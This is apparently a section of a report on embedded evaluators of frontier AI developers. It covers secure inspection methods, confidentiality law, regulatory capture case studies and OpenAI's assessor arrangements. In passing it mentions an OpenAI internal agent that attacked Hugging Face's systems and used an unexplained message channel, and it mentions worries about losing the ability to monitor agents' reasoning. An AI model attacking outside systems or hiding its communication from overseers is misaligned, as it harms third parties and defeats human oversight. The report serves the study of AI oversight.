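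Records of AI examiners alone would take too long to build up. If 60 examiners worked at developers for ten years without a leak, those 600 person-years would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly leak rate was below about 0.5 percent per person. That is fifty times the invented rate in the worked example. To show that examiners leaked no more often than the invented rate, the same 60 people would need a clean record for about 500 years. Governments would learn more from the records of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who have worked inside companies for decades, though someone would still have to guess how much harder spies would try to get an AI developer's secrets.

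## Ways to inspect confidential models without taking copies away

If storing a copy of confidential information adds more risk than letting people read it, inspectors could study the information where it is already kept. Similarly, in American patent cases, according to Charnock and colleagues, one side's experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, take no copies away and leave a log of every visit.

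### Rooms, escorts and vetting

Viewing on site would deal with two of the four ways a secret can get out through a government. Hackers could not steal the material from an agency that did not hold it, and a careless official could not lose it on a thumb drive. An official who wanted to leak, or who worked for a foreign intelligence service, could still memorise the important points. But nobody can memorise a model's weights, so on-site viewing protects weights much better than ideas.

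Inspectors who can examine data only on a developer's premises are limited to the tools available there. METR and Redwood, who relied on AI agents to get through OpenAI's records, could have done little in a reading room with one computer. A developer that keeps the data on its premises also has to supply computing power, and probably has to let inspectors run their own software.

Escorting inspectors makes it harder for them to copy files onto a phone, plant a recorder or enter offices they are not allowed in. Nuclear plants in the United States escort visitors through protected areas. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a nuclear site, the host country's representatives may accompany the inspectors. An escort cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they are allowed to see, and employees are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of an escort. Logging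 what inspectors do on company computers would catch much of the same misconduct while leaving interviews private.

Developers can also seat inspectors away from teams whose work has nothing to do with the inspection. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean rooms", isolated spaces where a few people may read sensitive data but not remove it. Separation prevents inspectors from overhearing secrets they don't need, but it also prevents them from overhearing a worried engineer. The developer also decides which teams are unrelated. In June 2026, OpenAI might have made an honest mistake and seated inspectors away from the team that had noticed its agents' behaviour.

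A company can stop inspectors from taking documents and files out of the building, but not from remembering what they saw. Researchers who use confidential health records often accept such limits, and staff screen their results before release. If an AI developer's staff screened an inspector's notes, they would learn what the inspector suspects, and the company could then prepare its answers or tidy its records. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which someone else holds the notes. If that person worked for neither side, the inspector would keep a usable record and the company could still object before anything sensitive left the building.

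Vetting is meant to keep out people whom a foreign service has recruited or might recruit. It failed with Ana Montes. It also takes time and can exclude good foreign researchers. Someone also has to decide which examiners to reject. The IAEA needs a country's consent for each inspector it sends there, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer with the same right could turn away an examiner who had embarrassed it before, so it would be safer to let the developer object and the regulator decide.

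A cooling-off period stops inspectors from taking what they know straight to a new employer. For one year, the American rule for banks, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), bars certain senior examiners from accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 and a possible ban from the industry for up to five years. The rule is aimed at examiners who might go easy on a future employer and leaves them free to join that bank's competitor, so a similar rule for AI would not stop inspectors from taking what they know to a rival developer.

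A cooling-off period meant to protect AI secrets would also have to cover jobs at rival developers. That would make it harder to recruit evaluators, because most employers who want experts on frontier models compete with one another. California largely refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a cooling-off period for private evaluators there might need to be backed by a statute. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with such a rule, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

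### Remote queries

A developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let inspectors query it from their own offices, through an interface that may also show some of the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically and recording everything they do.

When inspectors log in to use a model without receiving its weights, no one can steal the weights from them. But a thief who steals an inspector's login can still use the model, which is serious if the developer has removed its safeguards, and can train another model on its answers.

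The developer can read the inspector's questions, which weakens the inspection because the questions may end up in a later model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. An inspector whose questions draw on classified knowledge of weapons may be unable to send them at all.

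### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is designed to let an inspector test a model without seeing the model itself, and without the developer seeing the test questions. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test goes roughly as follows.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise the chip's digital signature.
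2. One party starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key for encrypting the memory.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party checks that it matches the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer sends in the model and the inspector sends in the questions, both encrypted. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

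The parties may also want to hide some of their code from each other, which makes that code hard to approve. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An inspector can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't copying the questions, without learning how the model works.

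The system still depends on trusting the manufacturer. The manufacturer could help the computer's owner cheat, and a leak of the manufacturer's secrets would break the protection for everyone.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for inspecting confidential models without taking copies away, first tried it across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Britain's AISI and from Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which computation took 71 seconds. The pilot did not hide the model's design, which a developer would want to keep private in a real evaluation.

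In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a more realistic trial. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own test of harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

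This is real progress, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report on what software the enclave contained. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and both evaluators, disclose all of these limits.

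Model size is another problem. The trial used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips. Secrets could then leak through the timing of messages between chips, a weakness the 2024 team said researchers still had to address.

Even a perfect enclave would limit what inspectors can learn. They get only the results that both sides agreed to release, and each new line of inquiry needs new code and another approval, so the method suits a fixed examination much better than an investigation. American officials are still interested, and in March 2026 NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on tests that keep both models and questions confidential.

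### What the law forbids and whom it lets in

None of these measures controls what an official says after an inspection. Confidentiality law is supposed to do that, but it mostly works by punishing leaks and will not deter a foreign hacker.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Penalty for a leak | Who may still get the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act | None in the article itself; officials face staff discipline, and prosecution depends on national law | Courts and criminal investigators |
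| US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Mainly federal officers and employees | Up to a year in prison, a fine and loss of the job | Courts, Congress and anyone else whom a law authorises |
| Public-records exemption for commercial secrets, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(4) | Nobody; it lets agencies refuse public requests | None | Courts and Congress |
| Rules on confidential bank supervisory information | Examiners and the banks themselves | Possible prosecution for misusing government property, with up to ten years in prison | Courts, Congress and anyone the regulator approves |

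Article 78 of the EU AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*) reaches further than the American Trade Secrets Act because it covers outside experts as well as officials. It also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for their task. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that this puts regulators at a disadvantage, since the AI Act does not define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming a trade secret. This worry seems somewhat overstated for frontier models, because a developer that wrongly refuses access risks a large fine, and Recital 167 (European Commission, *Recital 167*) lists the AI Act's effective implementation among the interests that confidentiality should protect.

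A duty to delete data once an authority no longer needs it leaves less for a thief to find, but it could also hinder inspectors. If a model causes harm two years later, nobody can go back to the file to see what the inspectors missed. California's AB 1405 took the opposite approach and requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years. The choice matters because the Commission may end up holding very sensitive material. A draft of its rules for evaluating models would have let it demand weights and access to the computers that host them, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover technical access and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

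The US Trade Secrets Act looks weak given the value of a frontier developer's secrets. Its maximum sentence is one year, while Charles Littlejohn received five years for leaking tax returns. Littlejohn was a contractor, and the tax law covers contractors, but the Trade Secrets Act generally does not. If Congress created AI examiners, it could adopt the tax law's longer sentences and its coverage of contractors. A developer also cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, though the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

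The exemption for commercial secrets covers information that an agency obtains from a company. It may protect an examiner's own conclusions only where they would reveal what the company supplied. A separate exemption covers examination reports on banks, but there is no equivalent for AI developers. A reporter's request for an examiner's findings on an AI developer could therefore lead to years of litigation unless Congress wrote a new exemption or officials classified the report.

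Bank supervision goes furthest in keeping inspection material confidential. An examination report belongs to the regulator even when it is in the bank's files, and the bank may not publish it without permission. A federal court can still order disclosure if a litigant needs the material badly enough, especially if it contains facts rather than examiners' opinions. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that shows a document to its regulator does not give up legal privilege against other parties. A similar rule would help an AI developer worried about the same outcome as Capital One, but only for documents that were already privileged.

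Confidential information is hardest to keep from legislators. The exemptions in the public-records law do not justify withholding information from Congress, and committees can issue subpoenas. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into the subcommittee's record. Viewing material on site also reduces this risk, because an agency cannot hand over files it never had. Anyone who wanted the files would have to seek them from the developer, which could contest the request to protect its own secrets.

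### One model in four places

American officials already test the kind of model that would be most dangerous if leaked. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and their agreements with CAISI support testing in classified environments.

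Suppose an inspector wants to know whether an unreleased model, without its safety filters, could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares four places to test this. In all four, the developer's own staff could still steal the model, as they could without an inspection.

| Place | Who else could steal the model | Who could tamper with the test | What the inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
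| A copy on an agency's ordinary computers | Agency staff, contractors and anyone who hacks the agency | The developer, by supplying a different model; after that, agency insiders and intruders | Almost anything about the model, including its internals and the effects of further training, but little about how the company uses it |
| A copy in a classified government facility | Mainly cleared insiders, since the computers have no outside connection | The developer, by supplying a different model; cleared insiders | The same, with classified questions as well, but no tests that need the internet |
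| Remote query | Nobody new gets the weights; a stolen login gives use of the model | The developer, which can change the model, read the questions or filter the answers | How the model behaves, plus whatever internals the interface shows |
| A room at the developer | Nobody new, unless an inspector defeats the controls on copying | The developer, which owns the computers | Behaviour and internals, plus the logs, staff and safeguards around the model |

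Testing a model on the agency's ordinary computers is hard to recommend. They allow roughly the same tests as the classified facility, but many more people could steal the copy. Testing there is faster because scientists without security clearances can take part. However, whoever runs a model also has to contain it, which AISI failed to do in July. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made since then and the work that remained.

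A classified facility makes sense when the test questions are dangerous secrets, but the model's answers may become secret too. If the developer's engineers lack clearances, the inspector might be able to tell them that the model failed but not which answer was alarming, which would make the problem hard to fix.

For most biological questions, querying the unfiltered model remotely would be enough, and the inspector could move to a room at the developer's offices if the results looked odd. An enclave could make either arrangement safer by hiding the inspector's questions. Working in the room is the only one of the four methods that lets the inspector find out what the company does with the model, but it also gives the developer the most control.

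### When the developer controls the room

A developer that controls the inspection room can control what inspectors see. It might load a better-behaved version of the model, provide logs that omit the worst days, or pick the interviewees most likely to reassure inspectors. Even an honest developer might supply incomplete records, like the first transcripts that METR and Redwood received.

Inspectors can partly answer this by checking that the model they test is the one in use. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The inspector compares the tested model's fingerprint with those of models running elsewhere in the company. If 5 percent of the company's servers ran a different version, checking 20 servers at random would give about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking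 60 would give about a 95 percent chance.

A fingerprint mismatch may be harmless, because developers often run compressed or slightly updated versions of the same model. Even when the weights match, two copies may behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or filters, so the fingerprint should also cover the surrounding software.

The developer's own computers would also report the fingerprints, so someone determined to cheat could falsify them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a test had run on the relevant model without revealing the model's details. The hardware could also prove that particular tests had run at regular intervals during training. Until developers install such hardware, inspectors could put the same questions to the test model and the one employees use, and look for unexplained differences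 in the answers.

A right to make unannounced requests would help inspectors check the logs. The IAEA, drug regulators and British food inspectors make surprise visits. An inspector who already works in the building could name a date, a team and a system, and ask to see the records within the hour. A developer would struggle to falsify every record in advance. Some requests would interrupt training runs or urgent work, so the rules would need to allow short delays while preventing anyone from altering the records in the meantime.

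Developers will sometimes have good grounds to refuse, but the rules could require them to put their reasons in writing. Signing a statement that a file contains nothing relevant to the test is riskier than calling the file "commercially sensitive" in a meeting, because an official or a judge could later open it and check. Over several inspections, officials could also see from the refusals whether a company kept protecting the same system.

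Written reasons don't help with records that the inspector has never heard of. A rule could require developers to give inspectors a list of their main systems, models and logs at the start, and to have a senior executive certify that the list is complete. OpenAI's leaders could not have listed a message channel they did not yet understand, but they could have listed the logs that contained the messages. An inspector with a right to search those logs would have had a chance of finding the messages.

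## Whether overseers placed inside a company stay independent and can make it act

An inspector with the right to search a developer's logs might lose independence by coming to trust the developer and no longer looking hard. An inspector might also find and report a serious problem but lack the power to make the company act on it. Public funding might help with independence, but it would not give inspectors that power.

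### How capture happens on site

An overseer can drift towards serving the firm it oversees, which is known as capture, even if nobody bribes it. An evaluator who spends six months in a developer's office eats lunch with the engineers and hears their explanation of a bad test result before anyone else's. The evaluator also needs their help to find and understand the right logs, and engineers may be less helpful after a harsh report. If the developer pays the evaluator, it can decline to renew the contract. The developer can also offer the evaluator a job, probably at a salary that a nonprofit or a government cannot match.

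After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described a culture too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that short assignments may not prevent capture.

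The evidence is less clear on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes overseers lenient. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. One would expect the opposite if banks mainly rewarded leniency. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules, and an AI developer might hire evaluators for the same reason.

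### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. The bank failed even though Federal Reserve staff had spent more than 20,000 hours supervising it in 2022, according to PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), which cites the Fed's own review.

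In that review, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but his covering letter also said that Federal Reserve supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

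The Fed had the legal power to order Silicon Valley Bank to fix its problems, so its main failure was in how it used that power. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Barr, who partly blamed a change in the Fed's own policy that he said had "impeded effective supervision". Staff had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. An overseer can therefore become too cautious without any influence from the company, if its superiors make every objection hard to justify.

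Barr promised faster and more forceful supervision. Michelle Bowman, who became head of supervision in 2025, instead warned that too much attention to process could distract examiners from a bank's financial risks. PwC, which has an interest in this because it advises banks, goes further. It would let eligible banks replace traditional on-site examinations with repair plans they write themselves, while supervisors kept their enforcement powers. Its complaint about paperwork seems fair, but Silicon Valley Bank already had a long list of problems to fix, and it is not clear that writing its own plan would have made it act faster.

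### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel cap of the reactor vessel. Leaking acid had eaten down to a thin inner lining, which had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were at the plant during the years when this was probably happening. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, found that the inspectors knew about acid deposits on the cap and air monitors clogged with acid. They did not realise what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", so it did fewer inspections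 and asked fewer questions.

That good reputation looks something like capture, but the inspectors' biggest problem was that they didn't know enough. Like OpenAI's leaders in July 2026, they saw warning signs without understanding them, and a more independent inspector could have made the same mistake.

The NRC's power to shut the plant down did not help either. The agency had asked plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to refuel. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its low estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC did not explain its decision for more than a year. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had acted in large part to spare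 FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

After Davis-Besse, the NRC prepared better for another corroded reactor cap than for an unfamiliar danger. An internal task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required more thorough inspections of reactor caps and taught its inspectors about acid corrosion. But it disagreed with GAO's recommendations to develop better ways to spot declining safety early and guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems until 2009.

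### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. The people who did this for the Boeing 737 MAX represented the regulator but were paid by Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

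A House of Representatives committee investigation published in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent said they were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

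Independence alone would not have been enough, because the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one, the specialists wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem behind the crash. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

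A law Congress passed at the end of 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturer's employees who represent it, and bars the manufacturer's managers from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. This risk is hard to avoid as long as the company employs the overseer.

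### Evaluators who depend on developers

None of the arrangements in AI is as compromised as Boeing's was, because no developer's employee certifies a model on a government's behalf. Accenture's work for Anthropic raises the most obvious conflict of interest. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that researchers who signed an open letter in September wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

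Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience of deploying AI for businesses and governments as a strength. It probably is, but it also means that a damning report on Anthropic's models could make Accenture's other work harder to sell. However, Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client. The deal is also non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to have several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. People would notice if a second evaluator kept finding problems that Accenture had missed. So far nobody has shown that Accenture softened a finding.

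METR depends much less on developers for money. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy addresses payment, but the field is small, and evaluators and developers may still be friends or former colleagues.

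A developer could also buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but when an evaluator is worth that much to a developer, its founders and investors have a lot to lose by antagonising the developer.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that, besides the question of who pays for a particular report, an evaluator will wonder whether an unfavourable one will lose it future business. Even an unpaid evaluator could be affected, since it needs developers to keep giving it access.

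The Center for Democracy & Technology, where Miranda Bogen works, warned about capture in a September paper. According to Broadband Breakfast, the center also warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers struggle to comply with them, and said that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. This danger is subtler than a softened report, because if developers choose the subjects, evaluators can report only accurate findings and still never look at harms the developers would prefer to ignore.

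### What OpenAI's assessors can do about a problem

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an assessor's powers. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides the computers and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can decline requests for more access, but Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

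If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This arrangement is better than the one for METR's first assessment of Anthropic, which had no publicly described way to escalate a concern. Its value will depend on the committee, which can stop a release, since nothing in the published terms lets Transluce do so.

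The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public, which would have to rely on OpenAI's directors to act.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping rumours out of the findings. But an employee's warning is most valuable when no document supports it yet, and OpenAI then decides whether the report can include it.

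Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. They also show that assessors have won the right to disclose many of the limits on their work, so readers can judge the reports with those limits in mind.

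### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

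Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

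OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the main requests in a letter from the three, including continued work with outside researchers. But it has not publicly explained the further breach of trust it mentioned. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the employees what the breach was.

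Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. However, even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. An employee who sees something alarming now has to guess which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

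The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR. It has not done so, since it included METR among the assessors it announced in November. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. A regulator or tribunal with access to the confidential evidence could say whether OpenAI had retaliated, without publishing its secrets.

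### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Rotation** means regularly replacing overseers before they grow too close to a company. Some of the best evidence comes from American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. The economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. Alternating between organisations can therefore expose leniency. The study is weaker evidence about rotating individuals within one organisation, which the NRC already did before Davis-Besse. Rotation would also be difficult in AI, because few people can do the work and each newcomer has to learn a complicated system.

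**Pooled funding** has unusually strong support from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so pooled funding may not explain the whole effect. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a model. Still, the experiment is the best reason to take seriously Anthropic's own view that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

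**A ban on other business** would rule out an evaluator in Accenture's position. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States passed a similar law that stopped financial auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The evidence is mixed on whether consulting fees made audits worse. A ban would at least remove a reason to doubt honest reports, though it would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators.

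**Protection for staff** who speak to overseers is meant to prevent retaliation, which is a well-documented danger. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that most of the identified employees who exposed them lost their jobs or suffered at work. Employees were much more likely to expose fraud in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. This suggests that protection works better when combined with a reward. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who warn the authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators, so an employee in Korbak's position could need a broader law.

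**A duty to report serious findings to government** would help an evaluator whom the company ignored. Under American securities law, a financial auditor who finds a significant illegal act must tell the company's directors. If they fail to act, the matter must go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors have seldom used this procedure, perhaps because most companies respond in time, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that triggers it. A rule for AI would work better if it listed specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, instead of leaving the evaluator to decide what was serious.

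Regulators need the power to halt a release when a developer refuses to stop, but they had equivalent powers at Davis-Besse and over the 737 MAX and did not use them promptly. The NRC did shut Peach Bottom, where operators were asleep on duty, a plain violation. The case for closing Davis-Besse rested on a disputed estimate of risk, and warnings about AI will usually be of that kind. One answer is to agree beforehand which findings stop a release automatically, and to require a senior official who wants to override the rule to publish reasons. The official could still choose badly, but could not wait a year to explain the decision.

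### Distance also fails

The FAA's distance from Boeing's engineers was part of the problem, although supporters of remote oversight can cite all these cases as reasons to keep overseers out of the building. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the plane's development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not know. Boeing's own employees had the information but were less independent than the FAA engineers, and not independent enough.

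After a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that its approach had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. At Davis-Besse, too, a remote specialist might have understood the acid deposits but would have had little chance of seeing them.

The NRC needed someone at the plant and someone elsewhere who could interpret what that person saw. AI evaluators could divide the work similarly. People on site would collect evidence, including things that seemed unimportant, and colleagues who did not know the developer's engineers would decide what it meant. Those colleagues would need the raw evidence, because a summary might leave out whatever its author had misunderstood. Developers may resist this arrangement because more people would see their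 secrets.

### A record that would show influence

Evaluators have already influenced public debate. According to the American broadcaster NPR, METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development worried researchers, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation. But cases in which an embedded evaluator made a developer do something expensive are harder to find. Anthropic's quick repair after METR's March assessment was useful but probably cost the company little.

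A count of accepted recommendations would be misleading because it treats them all as equally important. A developer that adopts 36 of 40 recommendations appears to have an excellent record, even if each of the four it rejected would have delayed a release. Evaluators should publish how serious each finding was, how long the company took to respond, and at least a rough estimate of what the repair would cost. The developer could also record its planned release date and safeguards before it receives the evaluators' report. Reviewers could later compare those plans with what the developer did to see whether the evaluators had changed a decision.

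If evaluators report no problems, the developer may be safe or the evaluators may have stopped looking hard. A second team could recheck a random sample of their work, as the inspectors in Gujarat did. A sudden rise in findings whenever a new team arrived would suggest that the previous team had become complacent, although newcomers might also raise more false alarms.

Two other records would be fairly easy to keep. One is how often the overseers discover an incident before the victim does. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The other is whether employees who talk to evaluators leave or are passed over for promotion more often than similar colleagues who don't. If they are, others will probably stop talking to evaluators.

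Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. The follow-up will be an early test of evaluators' independence. If the pilot's report is critical and OpenAI still broadens access, evaluators elsewhere will have less reason to fear losing their place for being candid.
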